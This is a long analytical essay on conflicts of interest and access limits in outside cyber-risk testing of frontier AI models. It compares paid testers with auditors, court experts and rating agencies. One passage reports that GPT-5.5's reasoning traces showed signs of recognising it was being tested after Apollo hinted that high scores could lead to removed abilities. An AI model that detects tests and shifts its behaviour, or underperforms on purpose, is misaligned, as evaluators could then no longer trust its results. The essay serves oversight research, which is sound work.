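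Irregular's investors also have an interest in those relationships, because they backed the firm hoping it would grow, and it can hardly grow in this market without the developers' goodwill. When Sequoia invested, it wrote that Irregular's position inside the labs gives the firm "unprecedented access". If a developer ended this access, Irregular would lose a fee and its investors would lose much of what they had paid for.

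An investor in a red-team firm may also own part of the AI company that the firm tests. Sequoia, which backs Irregular, bought into OpenAI in 2021, two years before Irregular was founded. Venture funds have no general duty to publish their holdings, so outsiders cannot easily find out how large Sequoia's stake is now, or whether Irregular's other backers own shares in its clients.

Even a small stake in Anthropic could be worth more than an investor's stake in the tester. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. At that price, 0.1% of Anthropic is worth $965 million, about twelve times the $80 million that Irregular raised. If a delayed release took 1% off Anthropic's value, the owner of such a stake would lose nearly $10 million. This conflict could affect a verdict only if an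 investor learned of the findings in time and pressured the firm, or if the firm's managers guessed what the investor wanted. There is no public evidence of either.

Irregular's other business gives it conflicting incentives. Its joint research with Anthropic is another reason to stay on good terms with a client. Its plan to build defensive systems gives it a reason to make models sound dangerous, because alarming findings help sell those systems. A reader can't assume that these incentives cancel out. If Irregular tests a model that uses safeguards it recommended earlier, it is also partly evaluating its own work, which accountants treat as a separate conflict of interest.

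### Faculty, Accenture and Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity in general, so that figure is not Faculty's fee.

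Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says that in the long run the money "should come from pooled or government sources", and that it is paying now because the work is important and urgent.

The larger conflict is that Accenture assesses Anthropic while also being its customer and sales partner. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, its family of models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

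Faculty might conclude that a new Claude model should wait two months for better safeguards when Accenture's consultants have already promised that model to clients. Faculty's staff would see the problem even if nobody at Accenture contacted them. An open letter that more than 100 AI researchers signed on the day of the announcement would rule out the arrangement, because its minimum conditions bar evaluators from having other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

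Accenture has some reason to want strict testing, because it installs Claude inside other companies and would share the blame if the model leaked their data or wrecked their systems. Anthropic also defends the choice on the grounds that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. But this reasoning is weaker for cyber misuse, where an attacker usually uses the model to target a stranger. That victim is unlikely to be Accenture's client and may never learn which model the attacker used.

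The arrangement only partly meets Anthropic's own definition of independence. Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year from other work, so it does not need Anthropic's fees to survive. But Faculty's embedded team exists because Anthropic pays for it, and Accenture has built a practice around Anthropic's product. The deal is not exclusive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Accenture will take on similar roles at other developers and that Anthropic will add other evaluators. Working for more developers would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic, but it would not change what Accenture earns from Claude.

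### METR's money and METR's access

METR has gone further than most testers to avoid taking developers' money. It is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and UK AISI is among its supporters. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

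METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for model use, and describes the amount as significant. It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Without them it would have to pay for model use or do less work, so the tokens are worth money. Adan and colleagues' scheme treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but treats credits from a developer as only partly under the evaluator's control.

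METR still needs the developer's consent. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access and said that METR would publish the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

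Other critics have looked for indirect funding from developers. Protos reports, without verifying it, a claim by the newsletter author Kevin Bass that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving says his organisation did not receive them. METR names neither organisation among its supporters, though it says it has many more than it lists.

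Even if the claim is right, the stake would bias a verdict only if METR's staff believed that a harsh report on Anthropic would lose them a grant, and that the grant-makers cared more about the share price than about the risks they fund METR to study. That pressure is much weaker than the prospect of a client's next contract. The stake would still damage the appearance of independence, and a donation policy that covers companies and their employees does not cover shareholders who are neither.

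In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations behind the open letter, more broadly. He finds that the same names recur on boards and in careers, and that much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk. The head of one member, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026).

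A shared background is a conflict of interest only if somebody stands to gain from a particular verdict. It can still produce bias, because people who learned from the same colleagues may make the same assumptions about attackers. This bias would not necessarily favour developers, since evaluators who joined the field because they fear AI may lean towards the more alarming reading of a test. Two verdicts from the same circle are therefore weaker evidence than two from people who have never worked together.

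### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has the least financial conflict of interest, since its staff are not paid from developers' fees. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list independence from AI companies, information security and access to classified material among the advantages of having government institutes develop tests, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* All three are useful in cyber testing, where a realistic scenario may depend on knowing how a hostile state breaks into power grids. They see cost as the main drawback.

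No British law obliges developers to provide models before release, so UK AISI, although publicly funded, tests what they offer. Its work on Astra also depended on OpenAI's cooperation because only OpenAI could switch off the classifiers that would have blocked the attacks. A developer that disliked the results could offer less next time. Doing so would hurt the developer more than dropping Irregular would, because ministers and journalists would notice.

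Governments can have conflicts of interest too. A government that hopes a developer will build data centres or open offices in the country has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with that developer. UK AISI staff don't earn more when a developer is pleased, but they answer to a department whose ministers may want that investment.

### An unpaid tester and a paid one

The four cases mix payment with appointment, which makes it hard to see how much each contributes. An invented example separates them.

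Five hypothetical testers are all competent and honest, and differ only in how far they trust real-world defences. Each sees a model complete five of ten attack scenarios, none of which a novice could complete. They assume that 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of laboratory successes would carry over to real targets, so they estimate 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 extra break-ins per 100 attempts. All five would call anything above 15 "significant uplift", so three would report it and two would not.

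In the first case, the developer chooses an unpaid tester. It has read the testers' earlier reports, so it picks the one who assumes 10%. The public then reads, accurately, that an unpaid expert found no significant uplift.

Suppose instead that a regulator picks one of the five testers at random and the developer pays a full commercial fee. If the fee has no effect on the tester's judgment, the average estimate is 21 and the chance of a "significant" verdict is 60%. If the fee leads the chosen tester to lower the estimate by a quarter, the average falls to just under 16 and the chance to 40%. That is a serious distortion, but the average is still three times the figure that the developer got without paying.

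The result depends on how widely experts disagree. If all five testers assumed between 35% and 45%, the developer would gain little by choosing among them, and the softening effect of the fee would matter more. Security specialists rate even a single software flaw inconsistently, so a wide spread seems more realistic for judgments about whole models. The regulator could also make things worse by assigning a tester who lacks the skill to bring out the model's full ability, because the resulting low score would reassure people without good reason. A developer that badly wanted to be believed might choose the strictest of the five.

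### Paying the tester and choosing the tester

Developers can defend paying their assessors on the grounds that someone has to fund the work. The skills are scarce, and people who have them can earn a great deal working for the developers. Barnes says in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier labs for staff. Thurnherr and colleagues add that, in fairness, AI companies should arguably bear most of the cost of evaluating advanced models because they stand to gain the most from them.

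Donations are an alternative for some testers. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. But METR works mainly on whether developers might lose control of AI agents, and a cyber tester that has to buy unpublished flaws on the open market would need its own donors. Those donors would have their own interests and could also stop giving.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out nearly the opposite policy from METR's. Apollo, which also evaluates frontier models, generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it accepts no money from organisations it evaluates, such as grants or investments, beyond payment for its contracts. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a developer stays out of that developer's evaluation. The idea is that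 being paid a normal price for defined work creates less of an obligation than receiving a gift.

Critics reply that the rules about money don't cover who chooses the tester. This concern predates the current arrangements. In March 2024, researchers asked companies to let independent reviewers handle applications for access, partly because companies were selecting their own evaluators, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would both select and pay the assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and for cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors.

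The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a developer can pay for an entire test without choosing who runs it, and scarce experts get paid either way. Developers would lose the ability to quickly pick someone they already trust with an unreleased model. The critics also have to say who should choose instead. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, and a single fund that appointed every tester would hold that kind of power.

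Rules like Apollo's stop a developer from paying more for a mild verdict, but as long as developers choose their own testers, a tester can still hope for another contract. Thurnherr and colleagues locate the conflict of interest in a tester's need for continuing demand from the companies it evaluates. A developer can put pressure on a tester without tying the fee to the verdict, because it can hire a different firm for the next model.

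## Whether payment and repeat business bend a verdict

Critics of contracted testing claim that a tester hoping for another contract will judge a model more leniently. Hardly anyone has studied this in cyber testing, but researchers have studied it closely among pollution auditors, accountants, court experts and credit rating agencies, who all work for clients with a stake in the result.

### The argument from incentives

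The critics' argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer picks the tester and can replace it.
2. The tester's income and access to future models depend on the developer hiring it again.
3. The verdict involves judgment that outsiders cannot check.
4. The developer prefers some verdicts to others.
5. Verdicts therefore tend to lean towards the ones the developer prefers.

A developer can replace its tester, but doing so may have drawbacks. Few firms can test frontier models for cyber risk, and a new one would lack Irregular's private tasks and its results on earlier models. Journalists might also ask why a firm had disappeared from the system card after a harsh report. These drawbacks protect testers for now, but they would shrink if more firms entered the market. Competition seems to have had this effect in credit rating, where companies pay agencies to grade how likely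 they are to repay their debts. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) cites Becker and Milbourn's finding that competition from a third agency, Fitch, lowered the quality of ratings from the two largest. A developer can also penalize a tester without replacing it, for example by ordering fewer tests next time.

Testers can reply that their reputation is worth more to them than any one contract, because nobody would believe a firm known for flattering its clients, and its verdicts would then be useless to those clients. Economists who have modelled rating agencies disagree about how well this incentive works. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, concludes that reputation keeps ratings sound, and that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than who pays for them. Herpfer and Maturana cite two other models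 in which reputation is not always enough to stop an agency from catering to its clients. A cyber tester needs readers to think it honest, but it also needs a reputation for being reasonable to work with among developers, who are the only ones who sign contracts.

Outsiders can sometimes check a verdict even though the tasks are private, because UK AISI tests many of the same models and attackers eventually use them. If a tester called a model's help "limited" and UK AISI then found that the model could take over well-defended networks, people would notice. But these checks catch only large errors. Honest analysts can reach very different verdicts from the same results, so a harsher second verdict does not show that anyone softened the first. A later attack using the model is also weak evidence of softening, because a verdict of "limited" help still allows for some help.

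The premise about the developer's preferences is the most doubtful of the four. Developers lose a great deal if a tester misses a danger. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* links the current calls for stricter oversight to a run of breaches by AI agents, including break-ins to government data. A developer worried about such breaches wants an accurate verdict. It may even want a verdict that its model is highly capable, because defenders will buy a model that finds software flaws. But a harsh verdict can immediately delay a release at the developer's expense, while the harm from a missed danger is uncertain, comes later and falls largely on others. The developer's preference for a mild verdict is probably strongest when a model is close to a threshold and the report's wording could affect whether it needs more safeguards.

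Even if all four premises hold, a tester's other interests can push its verdict in the opposite direction, as Irregular's interest in its planned defensive products does. The argument is therefore a reason to expect pressure on the verdict, but it doesn't establish how strong that pressure is or whether something else outweighs it.

### The price of a harsh verdict

A hypothetical firm earns $2 million a year from each of four developers. Its analysts privately think that one client's new model is dangerous. If the firm reports this, there is a 20% chance that the client will leave, so the expected loss is 0.20 × $2 million, or $0.4 million. If the firm softens the verdict, there is a 5% chance that the softening will be discovered and all four clients will leave, so the expected loss is 0.05 × $8 million, which is also $0.4 million.

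A firm that cared only about money would have no reason to prefer either course. Its choice would depend on the chance of exposure:

| Chance of exposure | Expected loss from softening | Expected loss from the harsh verdict | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.08 million | $0.4 million | Soften |
| 5% | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | Neither |
| 10% | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | Report the danger |

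Suppose a firm has n equal clients, a harsh verdict loses one of them with probability h, and being exposed for softening a verdict loses them all. Softening then pays when the chance of exposure is below h/n. If h is 20%, a firm with one client would soften when that chance is under 20%, and a firm with ten clients only when it is under 2%. Having many clients helps because a scandal would lose the firm more business, while any one angry client accounts for a smaller share of its revenue.

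Research on accountants suggests that a harsh verdict can also put off clients that didn't receive it, which this calculation leaves out. American auditors sometimes have to declare that a company's checks on its own accounts have a serious weakness. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) found that audit offices that issued more of these adverse opinions had slower growth in their business with companies that had received none. Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses* describes a conference version of the paper, which covered 885 local offices of 358 audit firms over 13 years. In that version, an office's average fees grew about 8% less in the year after it reported a weakness than they would have if it had reported none. That was on top of the fees it lost from criticised clients, who often changed auditor.

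If the harsh verdict also gives each of the other three developers a 5% chance of leaving, the expected loss rises to $0.7 million. Softening the verdict then costs the firm less as long as the chance of exposure is below 8.75%.

Individual auditors also face consequences for issuing adverse opinions on a client's internal controls. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, studied how audit firms reassign the senior partners who issue them. According to Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners*, the consequences were worst when the opinion was more subjective and the client more important. A partner who can point to a broken rule can defend the opinion to an angry client more easily than one who relied on judgment. This is a concern for cyber testing, where the verdict is highly subjective and every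 client is important.

These studies show that auditors lose business for reporting harsh findings, which supports the premise about income. They do not show that auditors withheld such findings to avoid that loss, because they cover only the opinions auditors issued. The pressure to please clients could also be greater in cyber testing. Many American companies must have an outside auditor by law, so an unhappy client has to hire another one, whereas a developer can usually stop buying cyber tests.

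The example also assumes that exposure is possible. A false score can be exposed, because the developer runs its own tests on the same model and an employee of the testing firm could leak the logs. Softened wording is much harder to expose. If "limited" and "significant" are both defensible readings of the same results, there may be nothing to discover unless someone wrote down that they believed one but published the other. The chance of exposure for a choice of wording could easily be below 5%.

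### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most thorough experiment on the question took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that may pollute heavily have had to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year to measure pollution and report to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licences, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

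Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, spent two years testing a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
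- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had matched the engineers' readings.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the engineers also took measurements at some of these factories, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

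Auditors hired by the factories they inspected filed badly inaccurate reports. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, while engineers who took their own readings found that 59% did. The auditors' dust readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit.

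Under the new arrangement, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Factories then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

Several audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported higher pollution at factories under the new arrangement than at factories that had hired them directly. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

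The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a factory could bribe an auditor whom somebody else had assigned. Some false reporting also continued under the new arrangement, with 39% of the auditors' dust readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

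Many of Gujarat's auditors also did much less work than cyber testers do. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements. Irregular, by contrast, publishes detailed accounts of the flaws its tests uncover, and nobody has suggested that it invents its scores. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

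The Gujarat study's account of reputation does apply to cyber testers. A Gujarat auditor had good reason to become known for leniency, because factories looked for lenient auditors and the regulator barely read the reports. Concern for reputation therefore pushed auditors towards what their customers wanted. Cyber testers have a more attentive audience, and a developer gains less than a factory did from a verdict that nobody believes. Still, reputation keeps testers honest only as long as developers want strict testers.

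### Bias that experts do not notice

The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their figures were false, but a cyber tester could favour its client without realising it. According to Duflo and colleagues, Bazerman and his co-authors argued in 1997 and 2002 that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If this is right, fear of exposure will not deter the bias, because the auditor sincerely believes the lenient verdict.

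Duflo and colleagues treat their experiment as a test of whether such ties can outweigh a change in incentives, and the auditors did become more truthful after the change. But auditors who visit a factory three times a year are hardly immersed in its affairs, and those who make up readings can choose to stop. The experiment is weaker evidence about sincere experts who spend weeks working alongside a client.

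A study of court experts comes closer to that case. In the United States, the prosecution or the defence usually hires the psychologists and psychiatrists who assess how dangerous a sex offender is likely to be. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 of these experts to score the same offenders from their case files. The researchers told some they were working for the prosecution and others the defence.

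The experts thought the job was real, and Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that only four guessed it was an experiment. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who made mildly slanted remarks that favored the side he claimed to represent. The experts earned $400, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the lawyer hinted at more paid work.

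The experts used two standard tools. The Psychopathy Checklist requires the evaluator to judge personality traits. The Static-99R relies mostly on recorded facts, such as age and previous offences, so it leaves less room for opinion.

| | Psychopathy Checklist (looser) | Static-99R (stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert does | Judges traits | Scores mostly recorded facts |
| Average difference between the sides | About 3 points | Smaller, in the same direction |
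| Pairs of opposing experts with a large gap favouring their own sides | 29% | 18 to 20% |

A gap counts as large here if it exceeds about two standard errors, or six points on the checklist. By chance, fewer than 3% of pairs should differ that much in that direction. Two researchers who score the same person normally come within two points of each other 92% of the time. The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations.

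The stricter tool reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. When the researchers sent the participants their scores, hardly anyone accepted that they were biased themselves. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, while older and younger experts suspected each other. A cyber tester's assurance that its client does not influence its judgment is therefore weak evidence, even if sincere.

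The hidden assignment matters because lawyers usually pick experts who already agree with them. Experts also pick their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would accept death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for either side or the court. Another 42 would take no such cases, and they also tended to be more opposed. The experts available to prosecutors were therefore more favourable to the death penalty than the profession as a whole. Security specialists who distrust AI companies may likewise turn down their contracts, so the testers who accept could be more lenient than the average specialist even if payment has no effect on them.

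Later experiments have not always reproduced the effect on final opinions. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case. The participants believed they were working for the defence, for the side supporting the prosecution, or for the court. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but the defence group gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement. A structured method that made participants compare every piece of evidence with every explanation did not reduce this tendency.

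The null result on credibility is not strong evidence that experts reach neutral conclusions, because participants earned at most €7, more than half were still students, and the sample was smaller than planned. The difference in emphasis may be more useful to readers of cyber reports. A paid tester and an unpaid one could both choose the word "significant" but describe different failures in detail and put different caveats first, and a comparison of their final verdicts alone would miss that bias.

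### Who pays for a bond rating

The court experts worked briefly for someone they didn't know. Rating agencies are better evidence about repeat business because they have assessed their own customers for half a century. Investors paid for bond ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974.

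Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category, and occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, where a conflict of interest should have the most effect.

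Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that ratings improved after the same change. Once issuers paid, the agencies that charged them became more accurate and timely at predicting default than those that charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. Bonsall argues that a contract gives a company a way to share private information with the agency, so the higher ratings reflected good news that investors did not have. On this view, S&P had been too harsh before the switch.

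Both effects could have operated at once. For Bonsall's explanation to hold, there must be a reason the good news appeared mainly where the conflict of interest was greatest. One possibility is that issuers with more to gain also had more reason to share it. Bonsall's argument applies directly to cyber testing, where a firm the developer trusts can get a model with its safeguards off and so assess it more accurately. But this access requires only the developer's cooperation, not a fee, and METR and UK AISI have received such models without charging the developer.

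A more recent result is harder to explain by private information. Herpfer and Maturana studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. The rate rises in steps, so only some downgrades cost the borrower money. On a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A did not change the rate, but a further downgrade to A- could add about $225,000 a year in interest. A rating agency that cared only about credit risk would ignore these steps when deciding whether to downgrade.

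Credit rating agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the downgrade would be one standard deviation more expensive for the borrower, a drop from roughly 2.6% to 1.9%. Expensive downgrades also came later. The agencies were most reluctant when their own rating determined the borrower's interest rate, especially for potentially more profitable clients.

Herpfer and Maturana tested several innocent explanations for the pattern. It also appeared after a crash in commodity prices that everyone could see, which makes it less likely that borrowers hiding bad news caused it. Comparing the same loan at different times gave similar results, which is evidence against the explanation that borrowers who chose such loans knew their prospects were good. Each test has weaknesses, but a single innocent explanation would have to account for all the results.

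The US government reached large settlements with S&P and Moody's over inflated ratings they had given mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and both firms promised to keep business concerns out of their ratings. After the settlements, the link between the cost of a downgrade and its likelihood was no weaker. Both firms also remained the leading agencies, whereas the hypothetical testing firm lost every client when it was caught. If that firm lost only one of its four clients, it would lose less money by softening a verdict than by standing firm, up to a 20% chance of getting caught.

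Changing who pays might only change the direction of the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of their investor clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might scrutinise the rating. A red-team firm working for insurers or for companies that fear attacks could similarly lean towards overstating a model's cyber risk.

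### What carries over to cyber testing

These studies make some bias in paid cyber verdicts likely, but they do not show how large it is. The Gujarat reports contained outright falsehoods, while the average bond rating moved by a fifth of a category. The bias in cyber testing is probably closer to that in bond ratings, because the firms are few and well known and their reports get some expert scrutiny. But cyber testing has fewer rules than either field. Regulators in Gujarat set limits for each pollutant, and rating agencies use a fixed scale that can be checked against decades of defaults. Cyber testers have no comparable standard for deciding whether a model's help is "meaningful".

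If the pattern from the court experts holds, a red-team firm's written judgments will favor the client more than its scores will. Whether a model captured a flag is like an item on the stricter tool, while how much the model would help a moderately skilled attacker is like an item on the looser one. According to Otzipka and Volbert, an earlier study of child abuse cases by McAuliff and Arter also found that experts sided with their clients mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Results leave little to interpret when a model fails every task or breaks into every target, but most fall between those extremes and leave more room for judgment.

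The loan study suggests that bias should also concentrate near thresholds. Crossing OpenAI's Critical threshold changes what the company has to do, much as one more downgrade could change Disney's interest bill. If payment affects verdicts, a tester should be noticeably more reluctant to use severe language about a model near that threshold than about one far from it. There are too few published verdicts to test this yet. Herpfer and Maturana had ratings from 2001 to 2016, while Irregular has published verdicts on five OpenAI releases in about a year and a half.

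In a court case, each side hires its own expert, so the judge hears opinions that lean in both directions. Cyber testing mostly lacks this protection because developers hire all the contracted testers. If payment biases those testers similarly, averaging ten of their verdicts will not reduce the bias. Agreement among them could then make readers more confident without making the verdict more accurate.

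The people who know least about the contracts are likely to be the most misled. In the loan market, the banks that made the original loans charged more where the agencies' conflict of interest was greater, by about 6% of the usual interest margin for each standard deviation increase in the conflict. Investors who bought the loans later did not adjust as much. A developer's safety staff can allow for a tester's cautious wording because they know what they asked the tester to do and what it told them privately. A hospital's security manager who reads the system card can't make that allowance without the same information.

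There appears to be no direct evidence from cyber testing. No published study compares paid and unpaid verdicts on the same frontier model with everything else held constant. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings, so the lack of proven cases is not reassuring.

The few available comparisons do not suggest that Irregular plays down danger. Its language grew more serious as OpenAI's models improved, and its account of GPT-5.5 was more alarming than the one from the government experts at CAISI. But comparisons this rough would not reveal a bias as small as the one in bond ratings.

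An experiment like the one on court experts could measure more directly whether payment bends a verdict. Researchers could give security specialists the same file of test results and tell half of them that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had. The 108 court experts received $400 each, for a total of $43,200. Researchers would not need a developer's permission if the test results came from a model that anyone can download.

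## Access limits and what they do to a verdict

An unbiased testing firm can still underestimate a model's cyber risk if the developer gives it too little time or the wrong version of the model. The developer decides what access the firm gets, and most limits on that access make the model look weaker than it is.

### What a developer can give or withhold

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time.

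The tester may get the final model or an earlier checkpoint, a copy that the developer saved during training. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that about a month later, a newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

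With only ten attempts, the difference could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation. A tester who had only the older checkpoint would have reported that no model could finish that range.

The developer also decides whether to switch off the safeguards and whether to share reasoning traces, the notes a model writes while it works. Traces help a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or fails on purpose. In one test, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, and Apollo could not have told from the answers alone that it may have recognised the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy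 third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model's traces showed moderate or stronger signs of this recognition in 52% of samples.

Information about the model includes the topics in its training data, the design of its safeguards and the developer's own test results. A tester can use those results to check whether its own scores are suspiciously low. Developers sometimes make a statement about their results instead of sharing them. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but the tester cannot verify it.

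### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but the Code doesn't specify what each involves. They propose three corresponding access levels, each including everything in the level below.

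| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, reasoning traces, checkpoints, a version that does not refuse, classifiers on or off | Further training on the tester's own data, and the probability the model gives each word | Full view of the model's internal calculations |
| Information | Outline of training topics, safeguards and internal tests | Detailed test methods and tool settings | Full internal test reports and details of training data |
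| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Term in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Release decisions that depend on the results |

Even AL1, the lowest level, is fairly generous. It includes both the unprotected model and the unedited reasoning that METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without much risk. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

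Developers fall furthest short on the time they give outside evaluators. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The match between the levels and the Code is the paper's own interpretation, and it warns that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply. The paper is based on public documents, so some testers may have had deeper access than it reports.

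### Two or three days with a model

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its typical turnaround is about 48 to 72 hours. It says pre-release testing involves at least thousands of simulations, usually on the new model and at least one older model for comparison.

Twenty business days is four weeks, so Irregular's turnaround is about a tenth of the period in the Code. The comparison is a little unfair to the firm because it arrives with its tasks and tools already built, while other evaluators may need part of the four weeks to design theirs. "Turnaround" could also mean one round of testing rather than the whole time Irregular has the model, which would fit The Indian Express's report that its tests take days or weeks.

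Still, some attacks barely fit into three days. Astra's attack on the official release of a browser took 41 hours in OpenAI's own test. A tester with 72 hours could run that attack once, with 31 hours left over, and could repeat it only by running several copies of the model in parallel. A tester with 48 hours would have seven hours left to check whether the attack was real.

Short schedules also make failures harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build special tools or rerun tests that failed. If a model fails a test because a server crashed, the tester may not have time to find the cause.

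OpenAI saw Astra succeed against hardened targets, and Irregular did not. They may have defined "hardened" differently, but Irregular may also have made less effort. Without the 64 helper agents that OpenAI's experts allowed, the same model might have failed against the same target. A reader would need to know how much time and computing power Irregular spent on its hardest targets to choose between these explanations.

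### How many runs it takes to see a rare success

Suppose a model breaks into a certain system in 2% of attempts. The chance that a tester sees no success in n independent runs is 0.98^n. A tester with 50 runs would therefore have a 36% chance of reporting that the model never got in. With 150 runs, the chance is about 5%.

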